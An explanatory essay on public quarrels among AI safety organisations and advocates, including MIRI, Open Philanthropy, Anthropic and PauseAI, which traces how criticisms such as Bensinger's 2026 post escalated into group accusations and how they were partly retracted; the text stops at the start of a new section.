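# Disputes Between AI Safety Organisations Online: How They Start, How They Spread and What Has Been Proposed

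## Who the organisations are and what they disagree about

AI safety advocates work publicly to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, either in organisations or on their own. They share the belief that AI companies may build systems humans cannot control, and many know one another personally. They also quarrel in public, mostly on X and the internet forum LessWrong. Some treat fellow advocates as opponents and accuse them of dishonesty or cowardice.

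Three terms come up constantly. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A person's p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is their estimate of how likely that is. A pause is a halt, usually by international agreement, to the development of the most capable AI systems. People who want a pause generally don't want to switch off existing products. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and leave current, safe applications in use.

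### The organisations

The oldest party to these disputes is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, at first, by MIRI's account, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky soon concluded that such a system might not share human values, and the institute spent most of the next two decades on this difficulty, which researchers now call the alignment problem. MIRI now says that its efforts failed to prevent the current emergency, that extinction is "the default outcome", and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone solves the problem.

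Coefficient Giving is a grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, and most posts in these disputes still call it "Open Phil". Coefficient Giving (2025) names Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, as its founding partner and dates its support for AI safety to 2015. *Navigating Transformative AI*, the page for its AI fund, reports more than 570 grants, which support technical safety research, policy work and efforts to bring more people into the field. The fund believes that AI could bring enormous benefits but also poses serious risks, including misuse, accidents and loss of control.

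Anthropic builds and sells AI models called Claude and competes with OpenAI and Google. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021 after a dispute with executives there and said they wanted to put safety first. Redwood Research describes its work as ensuring the safe development of AI through technical research, analysis and strategic advice, and it does not sell AI models.

PauseAI began in Utrecht in May 2023, when Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to campaign, starting with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI's *About Us* gives the goal as a pause in developing frontier AI (the most capable systems) until people can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control. PauseAI Global's charter (2026) describes a federation of local groups and chapters, and states that the movement is not against technology and does not ask for a permanent stop.

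Despite its name, PauseAI US is a separate legal entity from PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told potential donors in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that PauseAI is the name of the whole movement and PauseAI US is its official American body. In its listing on the nonprofit site Idealist, *PauseAI US*, the group demands a pause on frontier development "until it is safe to proceed". PauseAI has since withdrawn its endorsement of the group, according to the title of a LessWrong post, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

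The remaining two parties are communities. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers, and reducing AI risk has become one of its main causes. LessWrong grew out of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory and AI that Yudkowsky wrote from 2006, and its regulars are often called rationalists. Many people belong to both. Neither community has a membership roll or anyone entitled to speak for it, so there is no obvious person to answer an accusation against "the EAs".

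### Three disagreements

In 2023 people from across the field signed a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, the physicist Max Tegmark contrasts that unity with what followed and describes two camps. Members of one believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is coming anyway because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and that their own company or country had better build it first. Members of the other believe that nobody should race to build it. His label for the first camp, "Race to superintelligence safely", is probably not one its members would choose. The two-way split also merges three questions that people can answer in different combinations.

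One disagreement is whether people who fear AI should work at, or fund, the companies that build it. Those in favour argue that the technology will arrive whatever cautious people do, so it is better to have cautious people at the front. There they can study the most capable models before release, pay for research that nobody outside could afford, and set a standard that competitors feel pressure to match. Supporters of Anthropic call this a "race to the top". 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, has recommended that engineers apply to Anthropic.

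Critics respond by citing the founders' earlier work. In a long post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic points out that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that several future Anthropic founders published the research showing how reliably models improve with more data, computing power and size. In the critic's view, this work showed rivals how to build better models. The critic also notes that Google's leaders did not rush into large language models until ChatGPT alarmed them. The dispute therefore depends on whether somebody else would have scaled up these models just as fast. The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. The post openly presents one side, and this guess is hard to check, but so is the supporters' claim that progress was inevitable.

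People who agree about Anthropic may still disagree about whether to demand a pause openly or work for smaller gains. If MIRI is right that extinction is the default outcome, a rule that makes companies somewhat more careful leaves most of the danger in place. Governments are also unlikely to agree to a halt that hardly any respected experts request. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI claim that a mass movement for a global pause is achievable and "probably decisive".

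Organisations that favour smaller measures reply that a halt needs rival governments to trust one another, and building that trust may take too long. Meanwhile, they argue, testing, security, research and modest regulation can each remove some of the risk, and the people who can get these adopted are those whom officials regard as practical. Someone whose p(doom) is 5% also has more reason to give weight to the benefits of AI than someone whose p(doom) is 90%. The two sides disagree most sharply, with little evidence on either side, about whether asking for a modest measure builds towards a halt or teaches politicians that a halt is unnecessary.

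AI safety advocates also disagree about how bluntly to speak. Those who favour blunt speech argue that audiences judge sincerity by tone. Under *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a LessWrong post about hostility in the field, one commenter wrote that nobody will believe advocates are truly worried if they cannot bring themselves to call the people endangering everyone the enemy. Another argued that listeners rightly stop relying on speakers who start choosing words for anything besides truth. A third warned that calling AI researchers evil drives away the people whose minds advocates need to change. A different LessWrong commenter, despite having many complaints about Open Philanthropy, defended ordinary political manners such as networking, looking for common ground and avoiding offence. This commenter thought some rationalists use words like "power-seeking" and "deceptive"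 too freely about people who are doing no more than that.

This last dispute mixes up how much of their belief people should state with how harshly they should state it. A person can politely say that all frontier AI development should stop. PauseAI and PauseAI US both demand a pause but fell out over tone.

### Shared money, colleagues and friends

Most of these parties have at some time paid, employed or trained one another. By July 2022 MIRI had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy and over $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director of Coefficient Giving's AI fund, once ran MIRI. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders. Elmore also came out of the effective altruism movement. In *AMA*, a fundraising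 question-and-answer thread, she listed six years of organising effective altruists at Harvard and a research job on wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a think tank with roots in the movement. When PauseAI US needed money, she asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to vote for it in the forum's donation contest.

Funding has also been a source of friction. In one LessWrong thread, a commenter wrote that MIRI could no longer get funding from Open Philanthropy and guessed, with a good deal of uncertainty, that Redwood Research couldn't either. The commenter thought the funder now avoided anyone who might embarrass it or its main donor. Somebody else suggested that Open Philanthropy had only two grant-makers for technical safety and simply didn't fund much of it. The first commenter put that technical spending at around $50 million a year and called Open Philanthropy by far the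 biggest funder in the field. These are outsiders' estimates and interpretations of motive, but they show why a disagreement about strategy can feel like a threat to someone's livelihood, and why people may keep quiet about a funder and resent having done so.

In April 2026, LessWrong commenters argued over whether effective altruists, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic's leadership amount to a single group. One claimed that more than half of the safety people in effective altruism work at Anthropic, weighting people by talent. Another doubted this, especially if the count included talent outside technical research, and asked for the grounds. This second commenter also thought that Anthropic's leaders hold very different views from most effective altruists who work on AI safety. The first then cited spreadsheets compiled over several years and gave a best guess of about 55%, a weak estimate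 because it depends on one person's judgement of who counts and for how much. The second commenter did not deny the social overlap but disputed that it implied shared opinions, arguing that nobody considers MIRI and Open Philanthropy one camp even though a former head of MIRI works at Open Philanthropy.

The overlap may soon matter more for funding than for staffing. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that Anthropic's founders, employees and sympathetic investors had pledged or intended to give away $100–200 billion, depending on the company's value. The commenter predicted that the money would favour Anthropic, but noted that the founders' pledges are not legally binding. Another writer on the forum argued that shared colleagues, information and financial interests will make employees' giving converge enough to shape the funding, even though Anthropic employs thousands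 of people with diverse views, some of whom may fund its critics.

Ties like these leave almost everyone open to accusations of a conflict of interest. A LessWrong poster who distrusted Open Philanthropy included among their reasons Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic and friendships between senior people at the two organisations, and thought the friendships could be the bigger problem. The ties also make it harder to tell who is on which side. A commenter under *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* said a conflict is especially bad when reasonable observers disagree about whether someone is on a given team and each thinks the answer is obvious.

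### The quarrels of 2023 and what has changed since

Public disputes over these questions became much more frequent in 2023, after ChatGPT had brought the subject to a mass audience. That year an OpenAI researcher warned on the Effective Altruism Forum that campaigning for a pause could damage the field's culture, whose strength had been curiosity about technical problems. The researcher wrote that activism could lead people to oppose useful safety research because it might make AI companies look good, much as parts of the environmental movement reject nuclear power and carbon capture. Like the campaigners, the researcher wanted AI development to go more slowly, and thought the two sides disagreed more about culture than about substance.

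A commenter replied that one could argue the opposite. The commenter said that technical research might go too slowly, or speed up the race by drawing talent into the companies, while environmentalists had built broad coalitions and moved enormous sums into clean technology. Another commenter asked the researcher to disclose working for OpenAI, and the researcher did so within the hour.

The sharper quarrel was over responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company states in advance which safety measures it will have in place before it builds or releases models of a given capability. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, promoted the idea as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. On 24 October 2023, Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour attacked the idea and its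 supporters in a post titled *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*.

Leahy and Gabe, as the two signed themselves, began with reasoning they said they kept hearing in private, that stopping AI would be ideal but is infeasible, that an advocate who asks for too much loses credibility, and that the sensible course is therefore to push for something feasible, avoid outright falsehoods and keep quiet about the rest. They answered that hiding a belief in a way that predictably leaves others with a false impression is lying, whatever the intention. They wrote that Christiano's was "the loudest silence" and that Amodei had used Anthropic's scaling policy to paint the moratorium as an extreme position. They also complained that, because so many people praised such policies in public but said in private that a saner world would stop, they kept hearing that theirs was a minority view.

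In the best-received reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Daniel objected to the word "lie", which most people use only for false statements, and did not discuss the merits of a pause. He said that "mislead" would have made a better post. By analogy, he said, someone who favours a minimum wage of $20 an hour may campaign for $15 because it can pass, and is dishonest only if they conceal the preference for $20. Another reader, Alex, complained that a remark about wording had drawn far more votes than anything on the substance, and that the forum often dismissed unpopular views this way. Daniel replied that he was concerned about rhetoric that makes it harder for people to reach the truth together. A follow-up post, *On Lies and Liars*, addressed the complaint that lies of omission aren't lies, which its writer found disappointing.

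Daniel's analogy is sound as far as it goes, and Leahy and Gabe could accept it. They charged that people concealed their larger preference and that most fumbled when challenged to state it. A $15 campaigner who did that would be misleading the public. But their evidence was a set of private conversations that no reader could inspect, and the post generalised from them to a whole community. It also made little allowance for people who preferred the scaling policies outright or were unsure. The argument over the definition of a lie drew attention away from the factual question of how many supporters of the policies believed that AI development should stop.

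Since then, organisations have taken up the position that Leahy and Gabe called lonely. MIRI moved much of its effort to public communication in 2023 and added a programme on the technical side of governance in 2024. In 2025 its researchers drafted their treaty, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI now has people in more than a dozen countries. The critics of the cautious approach therefore now have staff, budgets and reputations to defend. They have also drawn more outside attention, some of it unwelcome. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), an article in Fortune, covered the questions that such groups faced after an attack on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

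### Disagreement, conflict, acrimony and enmity

People tend to use the word "infighting" for four different things. One is disagreement, as in the exchange about whether a pause campaign would damage the field's culture. The parties predicted different effects, gave reasons, and corrected a disclosure when someone asked.

MIRI wants to stop the work that Anthropic exists to do, so the two organisations are in a conflict that courtesy cannot resolve. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* stresses that parties in a conflict can still look hard for a solution that benefits both. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty of this sort, which would forbid dangerous advances but let people keep using the AI they already have.

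Acrimony is disagreement carried on with contempt, personal accusations or claims of bad faith. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* is acrimonious in attributing other people's caution to "lying for personal gain". Leahy and Gabe still hoped to work with the people they accused. The first step of their plan was for ARC and Open Philanthropy to announce in a press release that AI progress ought to stop. They also said that the people they accused could easily prove them wrong by publicly writing down that belief.

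Enmity begins when both parties lose that hope and stop looking for an arrangement that could benefit them both. A commenter under *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* expressed nearly this view, comparing AI developers to a scientist who runs life-threatening experiments on people without their consent. The commenter wrote that one doesn't seek mutual benefit with such people. "No compromise is possible", and if they won't stop voluntarily they are enemies. This is only one side's attitude, and another commenter remarked that enmity is often lopsided in this way.

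Alfour has argued that people on LessWrong repeatedly supported DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic despite having bad feelings about them, and that open enmity would have made the relationship clearer.

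## How a criticism becomes an accusation against a group

By April 2026, LessWrong readers were arguing about a quarrel that had begun on X with a fairly mild opinion. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, thought effective altruism had probably done more good than harm on AI risk, but with only about 55% confidence. Someone asked him what the harm was. He replied, then reposted his answer as a standalone post so it wouldn't sit deep in an existing discussion.

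Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied at similar length and accused MIRI of trying to sabotage other people's safety work. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research then objected to both men on LessWrong, and each of them withdrew part of what he had written.

### Bensinger's post

Bensinger began by noting that effective altruists had been a major early source of money and people for two of the leading AI companies. He then criticised two habits that he thought the movement had brought into the field. He wrote that effective altruists spin what they say for strategic effect instead of simply reporting their impressions. He also wrote that they use "modest epistemology", the idea that people should defer to respectable opinion over their own reasoning, as a convenient way to dismiss views they dislike.

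Next he wrote that "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" seemed to have a strange and perverse set of views. "Dario" is Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Shortened, the views were:

1. AI will soon be vastly superhuman, but good scientists don't speculate about new dangers. They worry only about what the data already show, which also makes them look credible and gives them influence.
2. Anyone who doubts that the technical problem is under control must prove it unsolvable, while anyone who wants an international agreement must prove that governments can coordinate.
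3. People worried about AI should coordinate to play down their concerns, so that they have allies and power if an important moment ever comes.

Bensinger wrote all three views in the voice of the people who supposedly hold them. In the second, the speakers admit to making coordination between governments harder for their own convenience.

His underlying argument was more careful than the list. He pointed out that in mature engineering fields, the builder has to show that a thing is safe, and nobody accepts "you can't prove this will kill people" as a defence. He also thought that society depends on experts blurting out what they believe. When specialists shade their statements for reasons outsiders can't follow, outsiders can no longer work out what is going on. He asked such specialists either to say what they think in full or to leave the conversation.

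### Alexander's reply

Alexander said the charge was untrue. Apart from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the collapsed crypto exchange FTX, he hadn't seen effective altruists do much lying or equivocating, or even be especially shy about their beliefs. He then quoted two people whom Bensinger might have meant.

According to Alexander, Holden Karnofsky, formerly chief executive of Open Philanthropy and now at Anthropic, put his p(doom) at 50% on his personal blog. Karnofsky also said that he constantly tells people the situation is terrifying, and that if everyone thought as he does, the world would probably just pause AI development. Amodei gave a 25% chance that "things go really, really badly" and wished for five to ten more years. He said he couldn't slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology, but that if America stopped selling China chips, he and Demis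 Hassabis of Google DeepMind could work something out. Alexander said this was basically his own position, and that if Bensinger meant other people, he should name them and say what they had said.

Alexander then wrote that any attack on Open Philanthropy for careful phrasing should start by admitting that MIRI was "directly responsible for all of our current problems". He said MIRI had introduced DeepMind to its funders, got Sam Altman and Elon Musk into AI, and built up excitement about superintelligence in Silicon Valley. He argued that a more strategic MIRI might have noticed that investors would hear the part about vast power and miss the part about destroying the world. He also wrote that he often meets people who took AI risk seriously because of his own writing after MIRI had put them off.

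Alexander said he backed the campaign for a pause in theory and had no better plan than trying many desperate strategies at once. But he wrote that MIRI "and a few other PauseAI people" were trying to sabotage every other strategy, hoping to force people into theirs. He thought that if they had succeeded, there would be no Anthropic, no safety-minded staff at any lab, and a race between companies with no serious alignment teams. He felt like "a chump trying to cooperate while you're defecting", and worried that any support he gave would go towards "knifing other safety advocates" while Altman built the technology anyway.

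Asking for names and providing quotations was a sound way to answer the post, but the rest of the reply had the same faults as the post. MIRI and PauseAI are separate organisations, and Bensinger was writing for himself, so "you guys" was as loose as "Open-Phil-ish". A commenter who knew how PauseAI UK worked wrote that the group spends essentially no time thinking about other safety advocates. The commenter also pointed out that MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes researchers who study the inner workings of AI models as heroes, even though it predicts that their work won't succeed in time without political action.

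### Shlegeris's objections to both

Shlegeris regularly talks to the people who ran Open Philanthropy's AI work around 2022, including Karnofsky and the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. He guessed that Bensinger had spent under 40 hours in his life discussing these matters with them. He too asked who was in the cluster, since Amodei's beliefs seemed to him very different from theirs. He answered separately for the two groups on each of the three views.

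| View in Bensinger's post | Anthropic's leaders | Open Philanthropy's AI staff of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Worry only about dangers the data already show | A reasonable statement of a simple version of their position | Wrong: they began thinking through misalignment in detail many years ago |
| Make critics of technical safety and supporters of treaties carry the burden of proof | A somewhat reasonable accusation | Wrong |
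| Coordinate to play down concerns | Not very representative: they don't see themselves as coordinating with safety advocates | Wrong: he had never felt any pressure from them to do this |

Shlegeris, the post's harshest critic, partly agreed with it about Anthropic. He thought Amodei sincerely believed the risk of catastrophic misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend, with disastrous results) was below 5%, and was badly wrong. Amodei's estimate also weakens one of Alexander's quotations, because the 25% for things going "really, really badly" must then cover a lot besides AI systems taking over. Alexander later said he thought Amodei saw a fairly high risk of permanent dictatorship or something like it. Someone who heard only the 25% could not have known that it included other risks.

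Shlegeris also objected to Alexander's reply, calling its charge about MIRI's history "quite unfair". He thought Amodei has trouble persuading people because catastrophe sounds implausible to them, and that most of Amodei's audience has never heard of MIRI. He rejected the idea of a plot. Some people at MIRI and PauseAI criticise other safety work in ways he finds foolish, but he thought they sincerely believed that the work is bad or that the people doing it are corrupt. He said MIRI uses very little of its support to attack other advocates and nearly all of it to warn about misalignment and argue for a pause, which he generally favours.

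His correction was itself acrimonious in places. He wrote that Bensinger should be ashamed, that readers should place very little trust in anything Bensinger says about other people's beliefs, and that he wished Bensinger would stop working on AI safety. He also attributed a motive to Bensinger and Yudkowsky, writing that they say false things about effective altruists largely because they are angry that effective altruists don't agree with them more.

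### Who the "Open-Phil-ish people" were

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, thought Shlegeris had defended the wrong people. Almost nobody on Shlegeris's list still worked at the grantmaker. Habryka took the phrase to mean Anthropic's leaders first, and then people such as Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, and the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. He found the post "strawman-y" but reasonably accurate about them, though he was guessing at what the last two believe.

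Shlegeris answered that it was fair to think of past staff because many of the complaints concerned past events. He added that the people Habryka had named had different beliefs from one another. Another commenter said that criticism of Open Philanthropy's view of AI automatically brought Karnofsky, Cotra and Carlsmith to mind because they had written the influential documents. The same commenter said that an organisation can change a great deal when its senior people leave. Habryka replied that a successor's beliefs are a better guide to the surrounding culture than a founder's.

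All three knew the grantmaker's history well and still could not agree on whom the phrase described, so a reader on X with less background would have had little chance. The dispute about whether effective altruists and Anthropic's leaders form one group grew out of the same argument. Habryka's reading also fits poorly with the public record of at least one senior person at the grantmaker. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that he has thought since 2010 that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose nearly all power. He said that people who believe something like this should make their arguments "loudly and repeatedly". Muehlhauser also thinks that most concrete progress comes from years of quiet work behind the scenes, and he gives more weight than Yudkowsky does to how little anyone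 can know about future technology, but neither opinion amounts to a plan for playing down concerns.

### What each man took back

In his reply to Shlegeris, Bensinger apologised for sounding harsher than he had intended, and said he had been wrong to turn a follow-up comment into a standalone post without adding the context. He said he hadn't meant to criticise all past or present staff of the grantmaker, many of whom he already believed had very reasonable views. He accepted that the phrase about the cluster was "needlessly confusing and sloppy", because it mixed the present views of Amodei and a few other leading figures with general habits that he traced to decisions made years earlier. He added that sarcastically embedding his criticisms in his summaries of the views hadn't helped.

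He still thought the criticism of the culture was substantially right and didn't withdraw it, but he was unsure how to divide the blame among Open Philanthropy, effective altruists in Oxford, MIRI and the rationalists. In a separate reply to Alexander, he said that milder conversations over the years had produced no serious reckoning, and that he had hoped sharper phrasing would wake people up.

In that reply, Bensinger also made a better version of his case against Anthropic. He wrote that Amodei gave his 25% figure in answer to an interviewer's question on stage, and that few people outside the field know what "really, really badly" means. He asked whether Anthropic's average statement, weighted by prominence, gives an uninformed person an adequate idea of the danger. He cited a statement by Amodei to lawmakers that described long-term risks as abstract and distant, and suggested approaching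 them indirectly through more imminent ones. Bensinger thought nobody who expects powerful AI as soon as Amodei does could justify those words. Alexander had quoted one of Amodei's most alarming statements, while Bensinger quoted one of his most soothing. A researcher could check what Anthropic's statements convey on average by collecting and counting them, but nobody in the exchange did.

In the same reply, Bensinger narrowed the charge against effective altruists but went much further than the original post in accusing Anthropic. He wrote that the company had lied to the public about whether its responsible scaling policy was binding, and to investors about not speeding up AI progress.

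Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. He had noticed several people who worked on MIRI's communications attacking effective altruists, and had assumed that if enough such people said something in a serious voice, it was in some sense an official message. Yudkowsky told him otherwise, and he apologised. He also mostly accepted that his complaint applied to PauseAI, Bensinger, some others and perhaps Yudkowsky, rather than to MIRI. But he couldn't think of a word for just those people. "PauseAIers" would include some he liked, and naming individuals felt "extra-aggressive".

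### Five steps, and what it cost to undo them

The quarrel got worse in five steps: Bensinger's answer lost its context, a vague label replaced names, a paraphrase attributed to people things they hadn't said, the writers inferred hidden motives, and a countercharge brought up the past.

The lost context would have been the easiest thing to keep. The question reproduced in the standalone post asked only what bad things effective altruists had done. A sentence saying that Bensinger thought their overall effect was probably positive would have changed how the rest read. He said this after Alexander had replied, at the start of an explanation more than twice as long as the post.

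Vague labels took more work to correct, and the correction was less complete. Shlegeris immediately asked for names, and commenters then repeatedly discussed who might be meant. Alexander's difficulty suggests that such labels are common partly because naming people feels rude. But a phrase like "Open-Phil-ish people" makes everyone near the organisation feel accused without giving anyone the standing to reply that a named person would have.

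The paraphrase also made it hard to tell what real experience lay behind it. One commenter, who thought Alexander was closer to the truth, said he constantly meets people who attack his work or make false claims about groups he belongs to. He had no comparable experience of what Bensinger was describing. He expected that it existed, but because the specific claims were false, he couldn't use them to work out what had actually happened to Bensinger. He thought the two posts were about equally wrong and that most people would have been better off seeing neither. He also expected that, without critics, effective altruists would have welcomed one post and the "doomers" the other.

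Claims about motive are hard to correct. Shlegeris noted that if people at Open Philanthropy privately held Bensinger's version of their views while denying it in public, settling the matter would take confusing private evidence. He doubted such evidence would support Bensinger, but readers had only his word for that. Alexander could drop his theory about MIRI because Yudkowsky could say what was and wasn't MIRI policy, but nobody can speak for the "EAs" in that way.

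Alexander did not withdraw the countercharge about MIRI's history in his answer to Shlegeris. Bensinger called it a myth that spreads because it is funny. He didn't think MIRI had brought powerful AI closer on balance, and said its caution about saying anything that might do so was one of the most annoying constraints on his work in his 13 years there. Another commenter argued that much of the early excitement came from elsewhere, such as Nick Bostrom's bestselling book on superintelligence. The countercharge did the most damage to the discussion of candour, because Bensinger had to answer it even though Anthropic's frankness in 2026 doesn't depend on whom MIRI introduced to investors around 2010.

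It also hurt people. Habryka agreed that Bensinger's post got some things wrong, but thought Alexander's response was enormously disproportionate and singled out the claim about DeepMind as absurd. Writing at five in the morning, he said he was seriously considering making it his last day. The LessWrong discussion ran to well over ten thousand words, some on tangents such as whether a rival company does any safety research.

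Smaller errors are easy to fix. Habryka took Alexander's remark about winning "a couple more years" to mean a short pause, and attacked it as a strawman. Someone explained that Alexander probably meant the delay if safety-minded people had refused to work on anything that speeds up AI. Habryka agreed that he had misread the remark but said he disagreed with the correct reading just as strongly, and this settled the point in two comments. The misreading concerned one sentence by one author, and nobody had to guess at a motive to correct it.

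### The ideological Turing test as a defence

Habryka also defended the three views on principle. He said Bensinger had never intended them to pass the ideological Turing test, which a summary passes if the people it describes would accept it as a statement of their own view. He thought summaries often shouldn't pass, though ideally the writer should warn the reader when they don't.

The principle is reasonable. A critic of a tobacco company doesn't need its executives to approve the description, and if someone's conduct implies an ugly belief, a critic should be free to spell it out. Bensinger said he had thought it was obvious that he was building his objections into the summary, but the post didn't say so. Its only hedge was that these people's public statements might not reflect what they really think, which leaves readers to suppose that the statements themselves matched the list.

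The first view, which is meant to expose a contradiction, has a further problem. Expecting vastly superhuman AI soon while refusing to think about its unfamiliar dangers is unreasonable, but the criticism works only if the same person does both. Shlegeris thought that neither Berger nor Amodei expects vastly superhuman AI in the near future, and that Amodei doubts there is much to gain from intelligence far above the human level. If he is right, they may be mistaken, but the contradiction comes from the summary of their views. Habryka answered, again guessing at what someone else thinks, that Berger accepts the possibility in the abstract but regards speculation about it as unscientific, and so has no coherent belief on the subject.

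Habryka had claimed that Cotra said things like the first and third views a few years earlier. Shlegeris didn't remember this, so he asked ChatGPT to search her writings, beginning with her long report on when transformative AI might arrive. He thought the search found nothing. The closest match was a note asking people not to share an unfinished draft widely. Habryka thought the same transcript showed some resemblance. He then had ChatGPT restate the views in neutral language and asked again, and it gave a qualified yes for the first and a strong yes for the third.

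By then, the third view had become that advocates should be selective and disciplined in presenting their concerns, to keep their credibility and attract allies. Almost anyone who has run a campaign believes this, so the strong yes is very little evidence of whether Cotra wanted people to coordinate in playing down the danger. Habryka said that he wouldn't defer to a chatbot on the question, and conceded that one of its main examples was largely irrelevant. He was about 75% confident that quotations existed in writing and offered to find them, which he said would take quite a while.

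A disclaimer would have warned readers not to take the list as anyone's own words, but they still could not have told how far it departed from those words. To judge that, they need the view as its holders would put it, then the critic's account of what follows from it, and a quotation or action that connects the two. Bensinger's later complaint about Amodei's words to lawmakers comes close to doing this, and readers can disagree with it without first working out whom it is about.

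### MacAskill's review

Bensinger had made a similar mistake before, about one person. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, posted a short critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on X, where it drew over a hundred thousand views. In a long response, *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bensinger described him as proposing that humanity put all its eggs in one basket by racing to build superintelligence, and as concluding that things would be fine as long as AI capability trends didn't change. MacAskill rejected both descriptions. He thought the book was closer to putting all the eggs in one basket, and said he expects humanity to make a mess of the future even if researchers solve alignment.

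Shlegeris contacted Bensinger to ask what had happened. He wrote that he had first suspected dishonesty or sloppy rhetoric, but had come to think Bensinger was genuinely confused. Bensinger later published the conversation. Shlegeris asked how Bensinger had read a sentence in MacAskill's review, "I think the risk of misaligned AI takeover is enormously important". Bensinger said it hadn't stood out to him. He had taken it mainly as a signal that MacAskill didn't dismiss the risk entirely, which would give MacAskill's criticism of the book more force. For all Bensinger knew, "enormously important" was a polite way of describing a one in 10,000 chance. He remembered MacAskill as having been mostly unconcerned about near-term catastrophe.

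Shlegeris believed that MacAskill puts the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5%, considers that much too high, and regards the companies as reckless. So Bensinger had discounted the plainest sentence in the review because of what he believed about its author. Shlegeris thought this was common at MIRI. He said that when someone says a thing will probably be fine because of some feature of the world, MIRI people often take this as a promise that a plan guarantees it.

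Some context was missing, MacAskill rejected the paraphrase, and Bensinger had looked for a purpose behind plain words. Bensinger also made a countercharge, complaining that MacAskill had strawmanned MIRI "a dozen different ways" and that hardly anybody seemed to mind. That complaint may well be fair. Habryka, who thought Bensinger was leaning too hard on one paragraph here, also believed that MacAskill had implicitly mischaracterised the book's proposals. The dispute was easier to settle because it involved no group label. MacAskill could say what he thought, and Bensinger linked to Habryka's objection at the top of his post and offered to apologise if he had got the view wrong.

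Bensinger still held that MacAskill had been cagey and that most readers would misjudge MacAskill's position as he had. Shlegeris disagreed. He said that Claude, working from the review alone, had also found Bensinger's summary inaccurate, and he suggested running that check in future. Bensinger said he should have turned the tensions he saw into dilemmas and asked MacAskill which side of each he accepted, instead of publishing his best guess with caveats. Some months later he published the three views of the Open-Phil-ish people without the caveats.

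### What Open Philanthropy would fund

In the Muehlhauser case, the accusation began as a comment by Habryka, which he introduced as speculation about a subject that is hard to get evidence on. He wrote that, as far as he could piece together, Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was even slightly right of centre. On 6 November 2024 another user copied the comment, including the warning that it was speculation, into an Effective Altruism Forum thread under the question *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift* (2024).

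Eight days later Muehlhauser, again as lukeprog, posted a correction of what he described as a growing number of misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's grants. He pointed out that it declines the vast majority of what it sees, for many reasons. A reader noticed that the correction did not say whether Good Ventures, which provided most of the money, would pay for right-of-centre work. Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures had indicated some time earlier that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI. He said the limits were fuzzy and far narrower than the rumour claimed. He added that his team regularly recommended such projects to other donors and had more money available than good proposals.

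The label "Open Phil" blurred the roles of two organisations. Open Philanthropy recommended grants and Good Ventures decided whether to pay for them, so a rumour that was wrong about Open Philanthropy was partly right about Good Ventures. Muehlhauser agreed to stop using the phrase "OP is funding" and said his team was already making the change. But his first correction had left out the part of the rumour that was true, which gave his critics something new to object to. One wrote that most readers must have come away believing that Good Ventures had no real reluctance about the political right, and thought this had done substantial harm.

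The critic then estimated that Good Ventures still accounted for about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and offered to bet that the share for 2024 was above 90%. Muehlhauser said this was false, especially for his own team, and gave one large counterexample. The critic calculated that it would take about three projects of that size a year for other donors' share to reach even 5%. Muehlhauser had already said he would rather not spend more time on the discussion.

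Muehlhauser later shared a colleague's list of occasions on which Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees had criticised AI companies, because some people doubted that this happened much. A reader doubted that one of the journalists listed, who wrote for the publication Future Perfect, had ever received Open Philanthropy's money. The colleague checked again and found that two Future Perfect journalists were on the list by mistake, and Muehlhauser thanked the reader for the correction. Good Ventures has since become willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy, case by case.

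## How each side comes to expect bad faith

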